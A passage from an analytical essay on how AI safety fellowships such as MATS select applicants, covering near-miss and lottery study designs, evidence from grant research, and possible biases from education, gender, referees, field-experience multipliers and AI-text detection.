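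Others worried about fairness, since the best applicant could lose the draw. One commenter thought this acceptable if the program stated the rules in advance and admitted how little it trusted its rankings near the top. Charities have run randomized trials like this before. Malengo (2025), which helps students move to Germany, reported early results from a trial with 318 applicants, 157 in the treatment group, and planned to include at least 850.

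If a near-miss study or a lottery records when each person got their first job in AI safety, it can also measure whether MATS gets people into the field sooner, which is Kidd's main aim. Suppose fellows enter the field six months earlier than near misses, but 80% of each group eventually enters it. A check at 18 months could then show a large gap, and a check at three years could show none. Together, these results would show that the program gets people into the field sooner without increasing the number who enter.

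### Exceptional fellows

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good objected that a cutoff study compares the wrong people. In a group of 15, the best three often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and the program exists mostly for them. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants doesn't measure the program's effect on the top three.

The specialist answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may change their careers least. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 also needs to know how the program would affect the next ten people. These are good reasons to do a cutoff study, but its results wouldn't settle whether the program as a whole is worthwhile. Getting one exceptional researcher started six months earlier might be worth more than bringing in several ordinary ones, and a cutoff study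 might not capture this benefit.

The objection also depends on programs knowing at admission who their best people are. At a validity of 0.3, one or two of the 63 people on MATS's waitlist would be in the top 1% of applicants for later performance. Some exceptional people are near the cutoff, but one cohort has too few of them to measure the program's effect on them.

### What near-miss studies of research grants found

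Researchers have used this design for years to study grants to young scientists. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder used a strict cutoff, so the researchers could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
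|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses, but winning produced no jump in publications or citations. Part of the funding gap arose because near misses stopped applying, even though most of them stayed in academia. Among those who applied, 25% of the near misses won a midcareer grant, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed roughly a third of the gap. The rest could come from the prestige of the first grant, or from the time it gave winners to write a better proposal.

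A later replication with 109,624 applications to 14 funding programs found a much smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding won funding later, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from existing differences between the two groups. A fellowship that compared its alumni with all its rejected applicants could overstate its effect just as badly.

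Rejection may also affect the people who stay in a field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 narrow winners of large US medical research grants with 623 near misses. Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently leaving the funding system by about 12.6 percentage points. Among those who remained, 16.1% of the near misses' papers over the next five years became highly cited, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure had made the researchers who stayed better, because the departure of weaker researchers could not fully explain the difference.

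The replication found the same pattern among people who reapplied, but no difference in citations when it included everyone from the first decision, whether or not they reapplied. Near misses with highly cited work were probably more likely to reapply, which would create the same collider bias that distorts the coding scores of admitted fellows. A fellowship study should therefore follow everyone near the cutoff, including people who left the field.

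Other studies of grants for young medical researchers also found little effect on output. In the UK, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reported that winners later raised more research income than unsuccessful applicants but were otherwise similar overall, although women who won gained more citations than women who lost. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian winners' papers and citations grew no more than those of rejected applicants.

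Most of these grants gave money to people who could already do research. A Harvard program that combines funding with a mentor and courses over two years is closer to a fellowship. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* (Bredella, McGroarty et al., 2022) compared 109 participants with 378 rejected applicants. It found that 92% of participants were still doing clinical or translational research, compared with 75% of rejected applicants. Participants were also promoted more often (81% versus 69%), but published at about the same rate.

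Bredella and colleagues acknowledged that the program may have picked people with more potential. The study used all the rejected applicants as its comparison group, although reviewers had scored every application, so a comparison near the cutoff might have been possible. The study's most useful lesson for AI safety programs is that tracking rejected applicants is feasible. The team used public profiles, publication databases and Harvard's own records to establish whether 363 of the 378 rejected applicants were still doing research.

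### Separating training from the credential

If a near-miss study found that MATS raises the share of people working in the field by 15 points, fellows might have got those jobs because they learned more, because a mentor vouched for them, or because employers liked seeing MATS on a CV. Admission changes all of these at once, so even a perfect cutoff study can't separate their effects. The Dutch results, with more grants and professorships but no increase in output, are what one would expect if recognition accounted for much of the benefit.

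A researcher can isolate the effect of a credential by varying it while keeping the person's skill the same. In *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent employers fictitious CVs and randomly varied the type of college listed. For business jobs, CVs with a bachelor's degree from a for-profit online college were 22% less likely to get a callback than those with one from a nonselective public college.

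In *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, Athey and Palikot (2024) took more than 800,000 learners who had finished an online course and encouraged a random group to share their certificates. A year later, people in that group were 6%, or 1.0 percentage point, more likely to have found new employment. Both groups had completed their courses, so the difference came from displaying the certificate rather than from what they learned. Most of these learners lived in developing countries and had no college degree, so listing MATS on a strong researcher's CV could have a very different effect.

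Fictitious CVs would be hard to use in AI safety, where employers often know the mentors and could quickly find out that a fellow didn't exist. Hiring managers could instead agree to rate CVs that they know researchers have altered. Each CV would describe the same project, paper and supervisor, and half would add that the work took place at MATS. If the fellowship's name raised the share of applicants managers would interview from 50% to 60%, the study would need about 385 CVs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 23 people Teichman interviewed would each have to rate about 34 CVs. Managers might ignore the name if they guessed what the study was about, so the CVs should differ in other ways too.

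A lottery could separate the two effects in real careers. The commenter who defended lotteries suggested giving people who lost the draw a certificate saying they had made the selected group. If a program gave the certificate to a random half of them, comparing that half with the rest would show how much the mark of selection helps. Comparing fellows with the certificate holders would show what the program adds through training, contacts and the mentor's reference, plus any extra credit employers give for finishing.

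These experiments would still not show whether the field gains a researcher or only fills the same job with a different person. To find out, the specialist suggested asking hiring managers who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the former fellow had not applied. 80,000 Hours did something similar when it reviewed its headhunting and identified 15 placements in which an organization hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

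## Whether admissions narrow the backgrounds of those who enter

Fellowships could add many researchers to the field and still draw almost all of them from similar backgrounds. This could happen before admissions, if only certain kinds of people apply, or during admissions, if programs favor applicants from certain backgrounds. Recruiting in new places can change who applies, but programs would have to score or review applications differently to change whom they choose from the same pool.

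When applicants with some trait are admitted more often, they may be better prepared, or reviewers may be rewarding the trait itself. Mentors' ratings of fellows help distinguish these explanations. If a program sets a lower standard for applicants with a familiar degree or referee, the fellows admitted under that standard should get somewhat lower ratings than the others. The test is rough, because groups held to the same standard can still have different average ratings.

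### Formal education

MATS has published the education levels of its applicants for five cohorts.

| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| Winter 2025 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

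In the table, the bachelor's share of MATS applicants fell from 44% to 35% up to winter 2026, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. This contradicts MATS's written summary, which describes a slow trend toward applicants with fewer formal credentials and a growing bachelor's share. The pool became more academic because more people with doctoral training applied. Their number rose from about 240 in summer 2024 to about 390 in summer 2025, while the number of applicants at bachelor's level was about 520 in both rounds.

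The 8% doctoral-level share for summer 2026 probably doesn't reflect a real drop. That row adds up to only 75%, so about 550 applicants are missing from it. MATS rewrote its form that year, and the analysis may have failed to recognize one of the new answers. If all the missing applicants were at doctoral level, the true share would be 33%, the highest of the five.

Less is known about the people who got in. Of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% had a PhD or were working on one, 30% had reached master's level, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were in college, and 3% had no college education. Among applicants to the next cohort, 20% were at the doctoral level, so MATS may have slightly favored doctoral applicants. But only about 18 of the fellows were at that level, and chance could easily explain the difference.

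Most of those fellows had no doctoral training, which fits Anthropic's statement that its own applicants don't need a PhD. Anthropic names physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity among the fields its successful fellows came from, but gives no breakdown by degree, so it's unclear how many applicants without a PhD get in.

ARENA runs a five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London for people moving into AI safety. Of the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course, 12 had or were pursuing doctorates, eight master's degrees and six bachelor's degrees. ARENA called this its "most academically senior cohort to date". Earlier courses had drawn more on mid-career software engineers. Applications had risen from about 370 to 571, so the intake became more academic as competition grew, as critics of hard selection would expect. However, ARENA doesn't report its applicants' degrees,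 so the shift could reflect a change in who applied. The new participants also rated their own skills in the course's main subjects lower than the previous group had, so ARENA was not just picking people who already knew the material.

Very few people without any college education apply to MATS. CIO Dive, citing LinkedIn, reports that 91% of AI jobs in the wider US market go to people with at least a bachelor's degree.

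MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that none of the features it examined, including education, was a consistently strong predictor of mentors' ratings. MATS therefore has no good evidence that fellows with higher degrees do better work. As with coding scores, though, data on fellows alone can't show whether degrees would help MATS judge its applicants as a whole.

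### Gender, race and language

MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares how often men and women passed the mentors' bar, which in 2026 meant getting an offer or a place on the waitlist. The women's share in this table is calculated from MATS's counts and covers only people who gave their gender.

| Cohort | Applicants who gave their gender | Women's share of these | Men who passed | Women who passed |
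|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 59% | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 58% | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 54% | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 62% | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. For summer 2026, the 95% intervals run from 6.7% to 10.2% for men and from 4.9% to 9.8% for women, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Over all four cohorts, 8.2% of 2,376 men and 7.8% of 989 women passed. The interval for that 0.4-point gap runs from 1.6 points in women's favor to 2.4 points in men's.

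Missing gender data makes the comparison of men's and women's pass rates less reassuring. About 830 people in the summer 2026 pool have no recorded gender, and roughly 82 of them (9.9%) passed. If all of them were men, the pass rates would be 9.0% for men and 7.0% for women, but if all were women, the rates would be 8.3% for men and 8.9% for women. MATS's models of mentor ratings leave out gender, so they can't show whether the women it admits do better or worse than the men.

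On this evidence, women are scarce mainly because fewer of them apply, though their share of applicants has risen in every cohort. LinkedIn's figures, as CIO Dive reports them, put women at 26% of US AI hires in 2025 and 18% of technical staff positions, so MATS's applicants include more women than the technical jobs many of them want. (MATS also reports that nonbinary applicants became more common, but by its own counts their share fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.)

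MATS has too little data on race to support a conclusion either way. Many answers are missing for winter 2026, and most groups are small. If 50 people from one group applied and four passed, the 95% confidence interval for that group's pass rate would run from about 3% to 19%, too wide to reveal even a severe disadvantage.

Screening for AI-written text may also disadvantage applicants because of their English. MATS used Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. According to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation was classified as human-written.

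The innocent explanation is that the flagged applicants broke MATS's rule against using AI, or wrote weaker answers. Most of the flags probably reflect AI use of some kind, since Pangram flagged between 42% and 51% of answers to the policy and governance questions but only 7% to 12% of writing samples, and an applicant's natural style should have affected both about equally. But a flag doesn't show whether someone used AI to come up with the ideas or to fix the grammar, and MATS warns of false positives, especially for people who write English as a second language and use AI only to correct it. MATS could allow applicants to correct their English with AI and judge their reasoning in a short live conversation.

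### Professional field

The strongest preference in MATS's 2026 scoring was the multiplier on research grades, which favored people who had already worked on similar problems. Suppose three Empirical applicants each get 4 for research skills, 3 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills.

| Experience | Multiplier | Calculation | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly relevant | 1.00 | 0.50 × 4 × 1.00 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 | 3.50 |
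| Adjacent | 0.85 | 0.50 × 4 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Distant | 0.60 | 0.50 × 4 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 | 2.70 |

A score of 4 from a distant field counts the same as a 2.4 from a directly relevant one. The resulting loss of 0.80 points is larger than the gap between the average scores of Empirical applicants who reached the streams (2.46) and those who didn't (1.78), so an excellent biologist could miss the cutoff for this reason alone.

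There is a good case for some discount, because a fellow who spends half of such a short program learning the basics will finish little. In *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, MATS calls its multipliers "essentially optimal" and sees no reason to change them.

The evidence for that is weak. MATS tested how well different multipliers predicted which applicants the streams would rank, not who would do good research. The test used 480 people who had reached the streams, so the discount had already helped remove many applicants from distant fields. MATS tried only values from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience, so it never tested scoring applicants without the discount. No tested value did much better, but the data may be insufficient to distinguish between them.

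Evidence from another field gives some reason to worry about losing applicants from outside AI safety. Petersen, Ahmed and Pavlidis (2021) found that brain science research that both crossed subject areas and combined experts from different disciplines received 16% more citations than research within one discipline. A fellow from a distant field who works with an AI safety mentor is a small team of this kind. But citations measure attention as well as quality, and the researchers who form such teams may already have been unusually good.

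MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that nine fellows in winter 2026 had a referee from academic science outside AI. Mentors rated these fellows 7.90 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.38 for everyone else. With only nine people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that such fellows do worse.

The number of relevant skills a fellow already had also seems to matter little to mentors' ratings. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used a language model to count the skills that fellows in two cohorts were familiar with, had applied or had mastered, based on their CVs. The three counts explained 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' ratings, little more than three random numbers would. Human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%. As before, these figures cover only admitted applicants.

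The composite's weights may also hurt mathematicians. When MATS fitted the weights to best predict rankings, the weight on mathematics rose from 7% to 23% and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the strongest predictor of a ranking by an interpretability stream. Someone strong in mathematics but weak in engineering could therefore fail a central filter and never reach the mentors most likely to want them. MATS suggests giving each group of streams its own score as an optional aid for reviewers, but this would help only if MATS also used those scores at the cutoff.

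In policy and governance, selection depends on research experience. MATS scored these applicants for policy and technical relevance, and most had direct or adjacent experience in at least one. But MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* found that streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research grades. At the average rate for policy and governance applicants, they would have ranked about seven. A research program has good reason to want research skill, but the result also means that years of government work don't make up for a lack of research, which is part of the feedback loop that Clay described.

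By MATS's counts, people interested in empirical research made up 76% of applicants in summer 2026 and 85% of those who received offers, while Policy & Strategy applicants made up 20% and 13%. These differences depend on how many mentors each track had as well as on how the applicants compared, so MATS could change the mix by recruiting different mentors.

### References and earlier applications

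MATS tells applicants in *Summer 2025* that they need no prior experience in AI safety, but applicants with contacts in the field still had better chances. The table below shows the ranking rates for summer 2026, from MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, alongside mentors' ratings of winter 2026 fellows.

| Referee from | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one | Difference in mentors' rating | Fellows with such a referee |
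|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 | 32 |
| Government or policy | 12.2% | 8.3% | −0.15 | 5 |
| Academic AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 | 40 |
| Social science or humanities | 10.3% | 8.4% | 0.00 | 10 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 | 21 |
| Other academic science | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 | 9 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | −0.31 | 5 |

Only 11% of applicants had a referee at an AI safety organization, but these applicants made up 26% of those the streams ranked. The gap in ranking rates in the table is somewhat too large, because the "without" group includes 412 people with no categorized reference, many of whom left the process before MATS collected references. Excluding those 412, the streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a referee and 8.9% of those without one. The same correction increases the disadvantage of an outside-industry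 reference, with 4.4% of applicants who had one ranked, compared with 11.6% of those who didn't. MATS's summary lists government references among those that hurt applicants, but in the table, applicants with government references were ranked at a higher rate than those without them.

A referee in the field may have watched the applicant do similar research for months, which is the kind of evidence employers trust most. A public health manager or a software engineer at a bank can't easily get such a reference, however able they are. Applicants with referees from other industries may also have had less research experience, and MATS doesn't compare them with applicants with similar scores.

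Fellows with AI safety referees received ratings 0.33 points higher than other fellows, though chance could produce a gap of that size. If streams were merely favoring insiders, these fellows should have received lower ratings. However, two of the four ratings in the average are for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, which gives people already in the field an advantage. Among 59 fellows, having such a referee explained nothing about ratings beyond what the human reviewers' scores already explained.

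MATS nevertheless recommends flagging applicants' AI safety references to the streams, calling them the lowest-effort sign that someone is "in the field". If the review scores already take account of what these references show, flagging them would count the same advantage twice. It would be better for streams to read what the referee wrote about the applicant's work, with the employer's name removed.

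The lower ratings of fellows with referees in academic AI are harder to interpret. The gap of 0.49 points is about as large as chance usually produces, and one such gap is unsurprising when seven kinds of referee are compared. People with these referees also got in more easily, so some may have been admitted with fewer other strengths. With one cohort of 86 fellows, MATS can't tell whether it gives academic AI too much credit.

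Streams also ranked people who had applied to MATS before more often than first-time applicants (15.2% versus 6.2%), so returning applicants were 26% of the pool but 46% of the people ranked. MATS attributes most of their advantage to getting past the central filters, and in its summary treats the streams' view of the two groups as similar. But among Empirical applicants who reached that stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. The two groups' average composite scores were nearly the same, at 2.51 and 2.44.

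The streams evidently valued something in returning applicants that the composite didn't measure. Many may have spent the months in between doing research, and people who had come close before had more reason to try again. Others may have learned which mentors suited them and which answers do well on the form. Reapplying is easier for people who can afford to wait, so a program that mostly admits people on their second or third attempt may lose those who had to take another job. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got. It has not compared the mentor ratings of returning and first-time applicants, although its records from earlier cohorts should make that possible.

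### Agreement about AI risk

A fellowship can also narrow the range of views in the field by choosing people who think alike. Applicants who agreed most with MATS's ordering of AI risks were about four times as likely to get a ranking as those who agreed least. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* recommends keeping the question as an effective screen that takes little effort to use.

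Most low scorers may know little about the subject, in which case the question measures preparation. But an economist who has studied AI for years and worries most about something lower on MATS's list could score as badly as someone who answered carelessly. If MATS used the score as a cutoff, it would admit fewer people able to notice if its priorities were wrong. The score would add little as a filter anyway. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding it to the composite raised the AUC for rankings from 0.678 to 0.705, an improvement that chance could explain.

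Because MATS asked applicants to explain their top three risks, it could grade their reasoning separately from their agreement with its priorities. Knowledgeable dissenters would score high on reasoning and low on agreement. MATS could then check which grade better predicts mentors' ratings of the summer 2026 fellows. It should use only the ratings for research execution and domain skill, because a mentor who shares MATS's priorities may rate a fellow who also shares them as more committed.

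### Attempts to widen entry

Some programs try to change who applies. In its listing, Anthropic urges people from underrepresented groups not to rule themselves out too soon, but it has not reported whether this works. ARENA advertises in what it calls relatively narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. Seven of the 26 people who finished its 2026 course were women, compared with ten of the 29 in the previous course, a difference chance could easily explain.

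Athena, a mentorship program for women founded by Claire Short, goes further. Its first round matched 13 fellows with 12 mentors and included a week-long retreat in Oxford. According to Athena, some participants later joined MATS and other research programs. When Short sought funding for a second round, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who mentors for MATS, asked what the program had added, since those people might have got into MATS anyway. Short replied that she had not asked participants this directly. The closest question was whether they expected that Athena "will offer" advantages in entering the field that they couldn't find elsewhere. Ten of 12 said yes, but their answers reflect expectations more than results.

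One commenter on *Announcing Athena* doubted the studies it cited on the benefits of diversity. Another suggested the simpler argument that "we need everyone we can get", so the field shouldn't put off capable women. That argument doesn't depend on how diverse teams perform, and it fits MATS's data, in which women who apply pass about as often as men do. Scale is a bigger problem, since about 200 more women would have had to apply for women to make up 40% of the summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender. Athena was still recruiting in 2025, when *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* advertised ten weeks of remote mentorship.

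Other efforts target people with different skills. SPAR doesn't require research experience and reports that many successful participants had none. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the field now had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. It has since started a generalist residency with Constellation and plans workshops for mid-career people. It is too early for either to have published results.

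Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who consent, and hopes it will become the usual place to look for people to hire or admit. It would make strong applicants whom one program had no room for easier for others to find. But if employers search only there, people who have never applied to a participating organization will become harder to notice, and one reviewer's poor opinion could count against an applicant at other programs.

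Hiding names costs much less than starting a new program. In *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, Uchida (2025) sent each of 657 submitted papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and people from institutions outside the top 20. MATS made its central review partly blind in 2026. Women's pass rate relative to men's was slightly lower that year than in the previous three cohorts combined, but the change was well within chance, and MATS changed the rest of its review at the same time. MATS could learn more by having some reviewers see each application with names and institutions and others see it without them, as Uchida did.

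In 2026, MATS also let some applicants reach the streams without clearing the composite bar, including 14 through a route for people with CodeSignal scores in the top 10%. Streams ranked five of these 14 (36%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants who reached the streams. MATS concludes that the route clearly added value because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. But those lowest scorers had an average composite of 0.06, far too low for anyone to have passed on merit, so their scores were probably missing. The people on the coding route averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who reached the streams, so the route barely tested applicants whom the rubric undervalues.

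A second route was for applicants whom the language model recommended for a particular stream. Excluding those recommended only for Nanda's stream, there were 118 such applicants, and the streams ranked 13 of them (11%). Each additional person ranked therefore required reviewing about nine applicants.

Nanda runs his own selection process, and in earlier cohorts his applicants did a month of remote training and a short research project before he made his choice. Of his 23 trainees in MATS's summer 2026 data, nine cleared the composite bar and 14 fell below it. Streams ranked five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%), although MATS maintains that the composite was right to place the 14 below the bar. Nanda had chosen all 23 himself, and some of the rankings may have been his own, so the similar rates don't prove that the composite was wrong about the 14. Comparing the two groups' mentor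 ratings would provide better evidence.
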